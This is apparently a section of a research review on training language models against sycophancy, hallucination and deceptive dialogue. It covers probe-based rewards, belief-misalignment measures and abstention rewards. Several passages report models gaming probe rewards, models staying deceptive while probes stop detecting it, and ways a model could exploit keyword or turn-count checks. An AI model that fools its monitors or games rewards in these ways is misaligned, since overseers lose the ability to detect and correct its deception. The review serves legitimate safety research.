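### Reducing sycophancy without hiding it

Some penalties on activations do much less damage. The penalty that Fel and colleagues used against sycophancy is meant to stop the model from using a sycophancy direction, not from representing sycophancy. Let m be the strength of the model's preference for one answer over the other, h its activations and v the sycophancy direction. The penalty, averaged over the training examples, is

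λ · ((∇m · v)(h · v))²

The factor ∇m · v is the rate at which the preference changes as the activations move along v. If it is 0.5 and h · v is 2, the penalty equals λ. If training then reduces ∇m · v to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.04λ, although the activations contain as much of the sycophancy direction as before. The model could also lower the penalty by shrinking h · v, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that sycophancy stays detectable.

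The researchers applied the penalty to OLMo models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters while training them on preferred and rejected answers. It reduced sycophancy at all three sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as it was before this training and kept most of the benchmark gains from it. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly.

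The behavioural result doesn't depend on the probe, because it comes from the conversations in which a user objects to the model's answer. However, a model that kept a wrong answer after a valid objection would also count as less sycophantic by this measure.

This method needs access to gradients and a preference between two answers, so it differs from using a probe's score as a reward. The result therefore doesn't show that a hallucination probe would stay accurate if it were used as a reward.

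### When the probe's score is only a reward

*Features as Rewards* reports more relevant evidence from RLFR, the system for reducing hallucination whose reward comes from probes on a frozen copy of Gemma. Prasad and colleagues tested whether the grading probes still worked on the trained model. They generated 32 replies to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. The chosen replies fixed or properly retracted about the same share of errors whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's.

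This result is encouraging, but the test is weak because choosing the best of 32 replies had added only about one percentage point to the trained system's overall reduction in hallucinations. A probe that had become worse at ranking might have done nearly as well. The comparison also used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

A small student project had a much worse outcome. For a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles that a program can check. After ordinary training with the program's verdict as the reward, a linear probe could predict whether an answer was right with an AUC of 0.98. They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward:

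| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points while the probe predicted success with near certainty. The probe ran on a separate copy of the model, which Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced with the latest version each round. In RLFR the copy stayed fixed, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that updating the copy caused the failure.

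In another run, they multiplied the probe's score by the program's verdict, which is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that the program can read, and 0 if it finds no answer. A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 earns 0.099, while a right answer with a score of 0.6 earns 0.6. The model's first answer was right 61% of the time, compared with 58% when they trained it on the verdict alone, but this gain was not statistically reliable.

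Using the probe to select training examples also did no harm. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle, and training used only the four with the highest probe scores, with rewards still based on the program. First-answer accuracy was 60%, again not reliably different from the accuracy after ordinary training.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also describe a way to use the probe only to reduce noise, which they did not test. Ordinary training compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. They propose subtracting the others' average probe score instead:

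A_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} p_j

Here r_i is the program's reward for rollout i, p_j is the probe's score for another rollout j, and G is the number of rollouts in the group. If a right answer earns 1 and the other rollouts' scores average 0.6, the result is 0.4. The subtracted average doesn't depend on what the model wrote in rollout i, so it doesn't change the average direction of training, and a high probe score doesn't raise a rollout's own result.

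Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer when it has less influence on training, but their runs do not establish this. The failed runs were also the only ones without the program's verdict in the reward, so the verdict may have protected the others. All of these runs used one small model and one task.

The verdict is also hard to replace for factual claims in long answers, because no program can easily check them. This is why developers want to use a probe. A probe adds little where a program can easily check the answers, and the unreliable three-point gain is consistent with this.

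Other results are mixed. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) trained models against deception probes. Some models became honest, while others stayed deceptive but the probe stopped detecting it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that an ordinary penalty can make a probe less accurate even when no gradient passes through the probe. Preventing gradients from passing through the probe seems to reduce the risk but not remove it.

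### The debate over training on internal signals

Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They want to reserve probes and similar tools for checking finished models. If a developer trains only on a model's outputs, its activations can provide separate evidence about whether the training worked. But if the developer also trains on the activations and the tool then finds no problem, the problem may be gone or the tool may no longer detect it.

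Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended research on these methods in a February 2026 post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are more fragile than others. Even a probe that can be fooled may be good enough if the model learns the intended behaviour more easily than it learns to get past the probe. Nanda adds that interpretability tools have not yet been shown to work as a final check, and that he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

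A commenter on the post objected that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it hides problems. On this view, before using a method, companies should have to show that a detector not used in training still works. Nanda replied that "model internals" covers many tools, and that some may keep working when others fail. He also thinks it would be fairly easy for outside researchers to show that a method hides problems.

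Nanda worries more about probes that developers repeatedly retrain, because this might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. The evidence so far is mixed. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers updated their probes throughout training and could still fit a new linear probe afterwards. But Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed a feature from the activations of a small artificial network and found that frequent updates left a linear probe unable to read it, although a small neural network still could.

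Goodfire, which developed RLFR and has a commercial interest in such methods, concedes in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that simple ways of training against a probe teach the model to fool it. But it argues that the details of the design matter, and that its frozen-copy method held up over billions of tokens of training. It also reports that its probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. However, RLFR never used the probes that find and flag false claims as part of the reward, so their continued accuracy is weak evidence about probes that a model does train against.

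Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. Training tools must be fast, but a developer can test a model slowly and thoroughly before release. The testing tools might include language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire calls this solution hypothetical and notes that many current tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so they could fail together. The host of The Cognitive Revolution reports in the introduction to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, that both consider the methods immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today.

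The disagreement is therefore mainly about what developers should do until there is better evidence. Fel and colleagues tested language models of up to 32 billion parameters and say it is still unclear whether their largely favourable results will hold for frontier models and longer training runs.

### Holding back a second probe and independent labels

A developer who trains on a probe should keep a second probe out of training. The second probe should be fitted to different labels, and preferably use a different layer and design, because two probes fitted to the same labels are likely to share mistakes. The developer should not use the second probe to choose settings or select the best run, because repeatedly choosing whatever scores well on a probe can also favor models that exploit its mistakes, even if the score never enters the reward.

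The second probe could still fail together with the first, so the developer also needs independent labels for the trained model's own answers. These can come from people or from a search system that wasn't used to produce the training labels. RLFR's evaluation isn't independent in this sense, because Gemini labeled both the training data and the trained model's answers.

A random sample of 400 labeled claims, each from a different answer, would be enough to measure an error rate of 25% to within about four percentage points.

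A developer can use one batch of labels to guide decisions during training and keep another unused until the final measurement. In the Stanford run, a check at step 40 would have shown the probe's score rising without any gain in accuracy, before the large fall. If a check shows this, the developer should stop training on the probe. A new probe fitted to labelled answers from the trained model may restore monitoring, but it won't correct the false statements the model has learned to make.

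## Rewarding a model for leaving its listener with true beliefs

The probes and fact-checks described so far are applied to individual statements. But a user can leave a conversation with false beliefs even if every statement in it was true, and a reward that counts only false statements doesn't prevent this. *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model with a reward based on what its listener believed at the end of the conversation.

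### How true statements mislead

In one of their example conversations, a customer wants a light laptop with a long battery life and a touchscreen, but the laptop on offer has none of these. When the customer asks about the screen, the sales assistant praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". When asked about the battery, the assistant says that most people get through the workday with moderate use. The customer ends up believing that the laptop has all three features. A language model acting as judge marked none of the assistant's replies as deceptive.

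Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish three ways to mislead. Fabrication is stating something false, omission is leaving out something relevant, and pragmatic distortion is using true statements to suggest something false. They surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Omission is harder to test than fabrication because someone has to specify what the model should have said, and pragmatic distortion is harder because someone has to judge what the listener would infer.

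A listener's inferences depend on what they already believe. If a seller truthfully says a house has many bathrooms, the buyer may wrongly assume it has many bedrooms. A false statement can even improve the buyer's beliefs. Suppose a small house has many bedrooms and the seller calls it big. The buyer is now wrong about the size but may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms, which could matter more.

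Misleading effects can also build up over many turns. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who is unsure about a claim that is true in the simulation, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion drawn at random according to their current belief. The chatbot then mentions one of two relevant facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked its fact at random. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks the fact that best supports the opinion the user just voiced.

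A short calculation shows how this can go wrong without a single invented fact. When the user voices the false opinion, the chatbot can support it unless both facts favour the truth, so it does so with a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When the user voices the true opinion, the chatbot mentions a fact on the other side only if it has nothing else, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. If q is the probability that the user gives to the falsehood, the next fact supports the falsehood with probability

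0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This is 0.40 at q = 0.5, the same as for an impartial chatbot, and it exceeds 0.5 when q is above 0.71. A few unlucky facts early on can therefore push the user past the point where true facts tend to strengthen the false belief. Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a surplus of twelve facts on one side takes the user from 50% to 99% certainty.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this rarer, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The simulated users reason perfectly, so the results show that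 careful reasoning is not a full defence. The simulation doesn't measure how often real people are misled.

Tests with language models also suggest that short conversations miss some of the problem. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 frontier models on long series of connected tasks, and some models that had seemed honest in short tests misled their simulated supervisor. *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) reports a small pilot, with only nine simulated users, in which a chatbot received periodic prompts to keep it grounded during 12-turn conversations. The prompts lowered its endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, but a single safety instruction did about as well.

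### Measuring beliefs instead of sentences

The house-selling scenario comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a speaker is deceptive if the listener would have had more accurate beliefs or a better outcome without the conversation. Fifty people rated how deceptive a seller was in a set of short exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.67 with the damage to the buyer's beliefs, 0.34 with the damage to the buyer's outcome, and 0.70 with a combination of the two. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.19.

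The 2025 work extends this to free conversation between language models in four tasks. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a tired patient, a charity worker asks for part of a donor's $2 bonus, and two negotiators divide books, hats and balls. In the house task, the seller knows five facts about the house: whether it is big, has a garage, is in a quiet neighbourhood, has a basement and has a backyard. The buyer has preferences about these features and, by design, tends to believe the seller. A separate language model, the judge, estimates what the buyer believes about each fact before the seller first speaks and after each of the seller's replies.

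Let φ_i be 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, and let b_i(t) be the listener's belief about it after the speaker's t-th reply. After n replies, the belief misalignment is

R = (1/n) · [Σ_i |φ_i − b_i(n)| − Σ_i |φ_i − b_i(0)|]

A positive score means that the listener's beliefs are further from the truth than before, and a negative score means that they are closer. Abdulhai and colleagues compared this with four other measures, all of which also rely on a language model as judge. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5:

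| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive the judge finds each reply, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Replies that the judge considers deliberately false | 0.609 |
| Deception count | Replies that the judge thinks are intended to deceive | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the beliefs end up | 0.788 |

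The two measures based on the listener's beliefs did best. With only 60 conversations, the true correlation for belief misalignment could plausibly be from about 0.67 to 0.87. Belief misalignment probably does outperform counting falsehoods, but its lead over deceptive regret may be due to chance.

A better reason to prefer belief misalignment to deceptive regret is that deceptive regret, used as a penalty, can discourage a model from correcting its listener's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, an honest seller corrects a buyer who wrongly thought that a house had a garage and a basement. The belief misalignment is −0.67, which correctly shows an improvement. Deceptive regret is 2, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5, because in this example it adds up changes of belief in either direction.

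### When truths cancel lies

Belief misalignment adds up the errors on all the facts, so improvements on some can hide damage on others. The following example is an illustration and not a conversation from the paper, where the judge seems to record each belief as simply 0 or 1. Suppose the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about every fact and fully accepts whatever the seller says. The seller tells the truth about two facts, lies about two and leaves one out:

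| Fact | What the seller says | Buyer's belief afterwards | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a garage (true) | It has one | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Has a basement (true) | It has one | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quiet area (false) | It is quiet | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Has a backyard (false) | It has one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Is big (false) | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The score is (2.5 − 2.5)/n = 0, the same as if the seller had said nothing about the house. But the buyer is now certain of two falsehoods, and if they mainly wanted a quiet area, they will waste a trip to see the house.

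As a training signal, the measure still favours honesty, because telling the truth about all five facts would reduce the total error to 0. Cancellation becomes a problem when the seller is also rewarded for securing the viewing. The seller may then earn more reward overall by lying about the one feature that decides the buyer's choice and offsetting the penalty with truths about features the buyer doesn't care about. Counting only the facts on which the buyer ended up further from the truth would prevent this offsetting, and would give a total of 1 instead of 0 in the example. Another option is to give more weight to the facts that matter to the buyer.

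Dividing by the number of replies creates a second loophole, because a seller that misleads the buyer can reduce the penalty by talking for longer. If the seller plants two false beliefs in a buyer who had none, the score is 0.5 after four replies but only 0.2 after ten.

The measure also treats omission leniently. If the listener already holds a false belief and the speaker doesn't correct it, the listener's error doesn't change, so the omission adds nothing to the score and the speaker only misses the credit for a correction.

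### Errors in the judge's readings

Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate omission with a conversation about a charity that has not yet helped 100 children and lacks the team the donor imagines. The charity worker says nothing about either point and keeps returning to a planned community kitchen in Kenya. The judge counted no deceptive replies, but the belief misalignment was 0.25. The researchers attribute this score to the omissions, saying, for instance, that the worker led the donor to believe the charity had already helped 100 children.

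The judge's record of the donor's beliefs does not support that explanation. It lists the donor as already believing this before the conversation began, so the belief added nothing to the score. The increase comes from two other changes. By the end, the judge recorded the donor as newly believing that the charity had high administrative costs and as no longer believing in the planned kitchen. The second change makes little sense, since the worker had described the kitchen throughout, and neither is a plausible result of what the worker left out.

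In the nutrition example, the score is 0.33. The researchers attribute it to the nutritionist's hedged answer about cutting out carbohydrates, which in this example does boost energy. Half of the score comes from the patient no longer believing that cutting out carbohydrates boosts energy, but the judge recorded that change after the nutritionist's first reply, which was about protein. The hedged answer came later, and the recorded belief did not change after it. The other half comes from the judge's final reading that the patient no longer thought exercise boosts energy, although the nutritionist had called exercise one of the most effective methods. The patient had said at the start that they wanted neither to cut out carbohydrates nor to exercise, so the judge may have confused what the patient wanted with what they believed.

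These are only two examples, but the researchers chose them to show the measure working well. Averaging over many conversations can remove random errors in the judge's readings. Systematic errors are more serious in training, because the model can learn to exploit them, much as it can exploit a probe's mistakes.

### What training achieved

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the house task. They fine-tuned it to continue example conversations, then applied PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In each rollout, the model played the seller for a whole conversation and received its reward at the end. They also tried REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as desirable or undesirable. They used about 9,700 pairs of dialogues for training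 and 2,400 for testing.

In the results below, the ± figures are standard deviations. The researchers rescaled belief misalignment to a 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better. Task reward measures success at the task, and higher is better.

| Model or training method | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base model | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
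| Fine-tuning on dialogues | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| KTO for low misalignment | 0.39 ± 0.27 | 0.28 ± 0.20 |
| KTO for both | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.20 |
| REINFORCE for low misalignment | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.20 ± 0.17 |
| PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

The reported 77.6% reduction in misalignment is measured from Llama 8B Instruct's score of 0.49 to the PPO model's 0.11. Compared with the base model, the reduction is 74%. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues lowered misalignment to 0.25, about half the Instruct model's score, with almost no loss of task reward. Reinforcement learning then more than halved that score, but the task reward was about a quarter lower than the Instruct model's. The researchers describe this as no significant sacrifice in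 performance, which seems to understate the loss.

It is unclear whether honesty caused the loss. A seller who admits that a house has no backyard will probably attract fewer buyers. But KTO training for task reward alone also ended at 0.40, well below the model's starting point, so something in the training itself may have lowered the reward. A PPO run that rewarded both honesty and task success would have helped settle this. The paper describes this combined reward, but its results table includes it only for KTO.

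The percentage is also hard to interpret, because zero on the rescaled measure does not mean "no deception". Before rescaling, a score of 0 means that the conversation left the listener's errors unchanged, and a negative score means that it reduced them. If the researchers mapped the full possible range evenly onto 0 to 1, unchanged beliefs would score 0.5. The Instruct model, at 0.49, would then have left buyers about as well informed as before, and the PPO model, at 0.11, would have left them much better informed. If they instead used the range typically observed in the house task, from −1 to 0.5, unchanged beliefs would score 0.67, and even the Instruct model would have improved its buyers' beliefs on average. Either way, training seems to have made the seller more informative, but "77.6% less deception" does not describe the change accurately.

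The standard deviations appear to describe the spread between conversations. With 2,400 test dialogues, a spread of 0.21 would leave little uncertainty about the average, but it suggests that results were uneven. For example, the average would be 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.21 if 78% of conversations scored 0 and 22% scored 0.51, which is about the untrained Instruct model's average. The real distribution is surely less neat, but some conversations must have gone much worse than the average implies. The researchers do not report repeating the training, so it is unknown how much the result would vary between runs.

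The effect of instructions raises a more basic doubt about the house task. The researchers told eight models to lie about the house or to be honest. Five of the eight got a lower misalignment score, meaning they seemed less deceptive, when told to lie. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models resist the instruction to lie, and that models asked to be honest may add so many caveats that they confuse the listener. Both explanations are possible, but an unreliable judge could produce the same pattern, and they trained the model on this task.

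The training data may also have been narrow. The description of the house task lists one fixed set of answers: not big, garage, not quiet, basement, no backyard. One of the paper's examples uses a different house, so the facts varied somewhat. But if most training conversations were about the same house, the model could have lowered its score by memorising five answers instead of learning to report whatever facts it is given. Testing the trained seller on new houses, or in the nutrition and charity tasks, would help distinguish memorisation from the more general skill, but the published results cover only house-selling.

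Two of the paper's other headline figures also need careful reading and should not be compared with each other. The paper reports that models deceive in about 26% of turns, and that models trained with RLHF, the usual training on human feedback, still deceive "at a rate of 43%". The first figure matches the average deception count across the four tasks, so it is a share of replies. The second matches the average belief misalignment, and the researchers' project page describes it as a distance from the truth.

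The paper's ICLR 2026 version has a new title, *Deception in Dialogue*, and its abstract gives the same figures, including the 77.6%.

### Ignorance and misleading

The seller in these experiments is given every fact about the house, so a false claim about the garage is a different kind of error from an invented birthday, where the model has no fact to report. The PPO result is evidence that training can change how a model uses information it has been given, but not that the model would become better at recognising when it lacks information.

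A high score also doesn't show that the seller meant to mislead. Shi and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for cases with evidence that the model has a goal, represents misleading the listener as a way to reach it, and chooses its words for that reason. Such evidence is hard to find. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 218 suspicious messages from a simulated market for which the agents' reasoning was available. The reasoning explicitly confirmed bad intent in only 33 (15%). The rest could be honest mistakes, or the reasoning might not have revealed the intent.

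In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining agents became more deceptive during training, even though they were rewarded only for getting good deals. A penalty for misleading the listener would counteract this incentive to deceive.

The evidence on RLHF is less consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two Llama models before and after instruction training. In the house task, misalignment rose from 0.37 to 0.49 for the smaller model and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger. In the nutrition and charity tasks, it fell for both. They write that instruction-trained models also tend to become more deceptive in the negotiation task, but their table shows a fall from 0.33 to 0.16 for the smaller model and no change for the larger. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made assistants more likely to mislead with true statements. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans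 via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the earlier paper's evidence to software bugs. When they corrected one of its experiments, they found no support for its claims.

All of these Llama models date from 2024, as do most of the others that Abdulhai and colleagues tested. The problem persists in newer models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 leading models on ordinary prompts and found that deception increased with task difficulty for most of them, and that larger models were not always more honest.

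If a speaker is unsure of the facts, belief misalignment can reward overconfidence. Suppose the speaker thinks a claim is true with probability p and can lead a trusting listener to any belief q. The expected error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, leaving the listener 60% confident gives an expected absolute error of 0.48, while presenting the claim as certain gives 0.40. The speaker therefore does best by sounding certain whenever the claim is more likely true than false. Squaring the errors would fix this, because the expected squared error is 0.24 when the listener is left 60% confident and 0.40 when the claim is presented as certain. The flaw does no harm in the house task, because the seller is never unsure. It would matter for a chatbot answering factual questions, where a reward for abstaining is a more direct remedy.

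An earlier method was better suited to uncertainty. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained a model to write passages that help a reader make good forecasts. A neural network simulated the reader, using each passage to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward depended on how good those forecasts were, so a passage could score higher by expressing an appropriate degree of doubt. However, the method covered single texts, not conversations.

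### How well a simulated listener stands in for a person

The PPO model was trained to inform one kind of listener, a language model that tends to accept the seller's claims. A lie would look almost harmless if a sceptical buyer's belief moved only from 0.5 to 0.6 after hearing it, and an honest seller would look deceptive if a gullible buyer read too much into small hints. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but say their listener is rational and avoids them. The odd readings in their examples make this hard to accept without further checks.

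One improvement would be to train the speaker with several kinds of listener, because a speaker that informs all of them well is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains simulated listeners to follow different mathematical models of how people change their minds. Some listeners follow Bayes' rule, while others distort the evidence or lean towards what they would like to believe. Each listener's reward is 1 minus the gap between its stated belief and the belief its mathematical model predicts. *OpenDeception* takes a related approach to evaluation, estimating how susceptible the user is as well as whether the speaker intends to deceive.

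Simulated listeners are hard to make realistic because chat logs record what people wrote but rarely what they believed. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulated users on real conversations, identifies this as a central obstacle. Using a language model as judge to improve the simulation can also make it less realistic. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained this way earned steadily higher rewards while assigning lower probability to what people had actually said.

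A reward could also depend on what happens to the user afterwards. In *RLHS* (2025), an evaluator rates a chatbot's advice only after seeing a simulated outcome of the user's decision, such as whether a purchase met the user's needs. This reward would penalize a lie about the one feature that mattered, even if everything else the seller said was true. It might not penalize a harmless lie, which would count towards belief misalignment. Both methods depend on a simulation, so the most useful next test would be to have real people talk to the trained seller and then ask them what they believe about the house.

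## Rewarding a model for holding back an answer in conversation and search

A reward based on a listener's final beliefs, such as belief misalignment, suits a model that has the facts and only needs to convey them. When the model lacks the facts, it should abstain, and several groups have tried rewarding it for doing so. The reward for abstaining has to be high enough to discourage bad guesses, but not so high that the model stops answering.

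### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c and abstaining earns r. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This exceeds r when

p > (r + c)/(1 + c)

With r = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.7/1.5, or about 47%. At p = 0.4, answering earns 0.1 on average, so the model should abstain and take 0.2. At p = 0.6, answering earns 0.4. C. K. Chow published this rule for classifiers in 1970, and the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose is the case r = 0. Some reward schemes and their thresholds are:

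| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Answer if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 47% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | −1 | −0.9 | 5% |

Models follow such rules only loosely when the prompt states them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the instructed threshold was 10%. It also cites an attempt to train a model with the threshold in the prompt, but the model's decisions still barely depended on the threshold.

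Training can enforce the rule more strongly, but it doesn't teach the model to apply the rule to each question separately. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so answering would earn less on average than "I don't know" if the penalty exceeded 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering, probably because its accuracy rose during training until answering was again the better choice. With a penalty of about 9, answering is the better choice only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The model could surely solve some of the test problems that reliably, but it ended up answering at most 3% of them.

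### Questions that arrive in pieces

People often spread a request over several messages. Someone might ask what it will cost to paint a room, give the size of the walls in the next message and mention the price of the paint in a third. Language models tend to answer before they have all the details, and then build on their wrong guesses.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models to hold back an answer until they have the whole problem. Their method, RLAAR, splits mathematics and programming problems into pieces and reveals one piece per turn. The model replies at every turn, and its replies stay in the conversation, so an early guess can lead to a wrong answer later. In 90% of the main training conversations, the model receives every piece and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer passes an automatic check. In the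 other 10%, the conversation ends with some pieces missing, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". In both cases, the reward is otherwise 0.

Early in training, the model rarely reaches a right answer in long conversations, so training starts with complete problems in a single message and records the average reward. It then splits each problem into two pieces, and adds another piece whenever the recent average reward reaches 80% of the single-message average. After the five-piece stage, the number of pieces varies at random.

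Li and colleagues tested the models on an existing benchmark with four kinds of task, two of which were not in the training data. The results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, are:

| Task | Accuracy with pieces, before | After | Abstention when pieces are missing, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.8% | 82.2% | 39.1% | 80.8% |
| Code | 35.0% | 44.8% | 28.9% | 72.3% |
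| Database queries (not trained) | 46.1% | 63.2% | 31.1% | 69.7% |
| Actions (not trained) | 48.5% | 52.3% | 34.7% | 69.7% |

The reported abstention average rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. The other headline figure, which rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, is the ratio of accuracy when a problem arrives in pieces to accuracy when it arrives in one message, averaged over the tasks. The average accuracy itself rose from 50.6% to 60.6% on problems given in pieces and stayed near 81% on whole problems. Two other models improved by similar amounts. Ordinary fine-tuning on conversations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, left Qwen3-8B's ratio at 62.7% and raised its abstention only to 49.0%.

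*Found in Conversation* (2026) points out that the benchmark has only about 100 problems per task, so a single score could easily be off by several points. Its method closes much of the gap without reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers, by training the model to imitate the replies it gives when it sees the whole problem at once. The paper finds that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to teach the model to hold back in earlier turns.

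### How much abstention to train

Li and colleagues varied the share of training conversations with missing pieces, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share with missing pieces | Accuracy ratio | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

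The researchers say accuracy falls because abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems. The reward gives a more exact explanation. Let m be the share of conversations with missing pieces and q the model's accuracy on complete ones. Always abstaining earns m on average and always answering earns (1 − m)q, so abstaining earns more when m exceeds q/(1 + q). Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 44% of the mathematics problems given in pieces, so the crossover is at 31%. The accuracy ratio falls most steeply when m is above 30%. A weaker model or harder problems would lower the crossover, so setting m to 10% is not safe in every case.

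The gradual increase in difficulty also mattered. Without it, the ratio was 63.2% and abstention 57.8%. Requiring the model to match its full single-message reward before adding a piece took more than 1,000 steps, compared with 90 for the 80% rule, and gave worse results. With a 60% requirement, the model moved through the stages too quickly and ended with a ratio of 40.9%, below where it started.

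### What a fixed word teaches

Checking for the word "Abstain" takes almost no compute, but the check ignores the rest of the reply. A model could write both an answer and "Abstain", earning the reward for the word when information was missing and for a correct answer when the problem was complete. Li and colleagues do not report that this happened. They scored the tests by having GPT-4o judge whether a reply indicated that the problem could not yet be solved, so the models did learn to write replies that a reader would recognise as holding back. But a user who left out the price of the paint would benefit most from a question about the price, and the model gets no extra reward for asking it.

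The models may also have learned to count turns. When training uses problems split into two pieces, a conversation is always incomplete after the first message and complete after the second. A model could therefore earn much of the reward by abstaining early and answering late, without checking what is missing. This strategy would also do well on the abstention test, which cuts conversations short. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to prevent this shortcut. Its 423 conversations are labeled at every turn, and in 21% of them the user supplies all the necessary details early, so a model can't infer the label from the turn number alone. Testing RLAAR's models on this benchmark would show how much they rely on timing.

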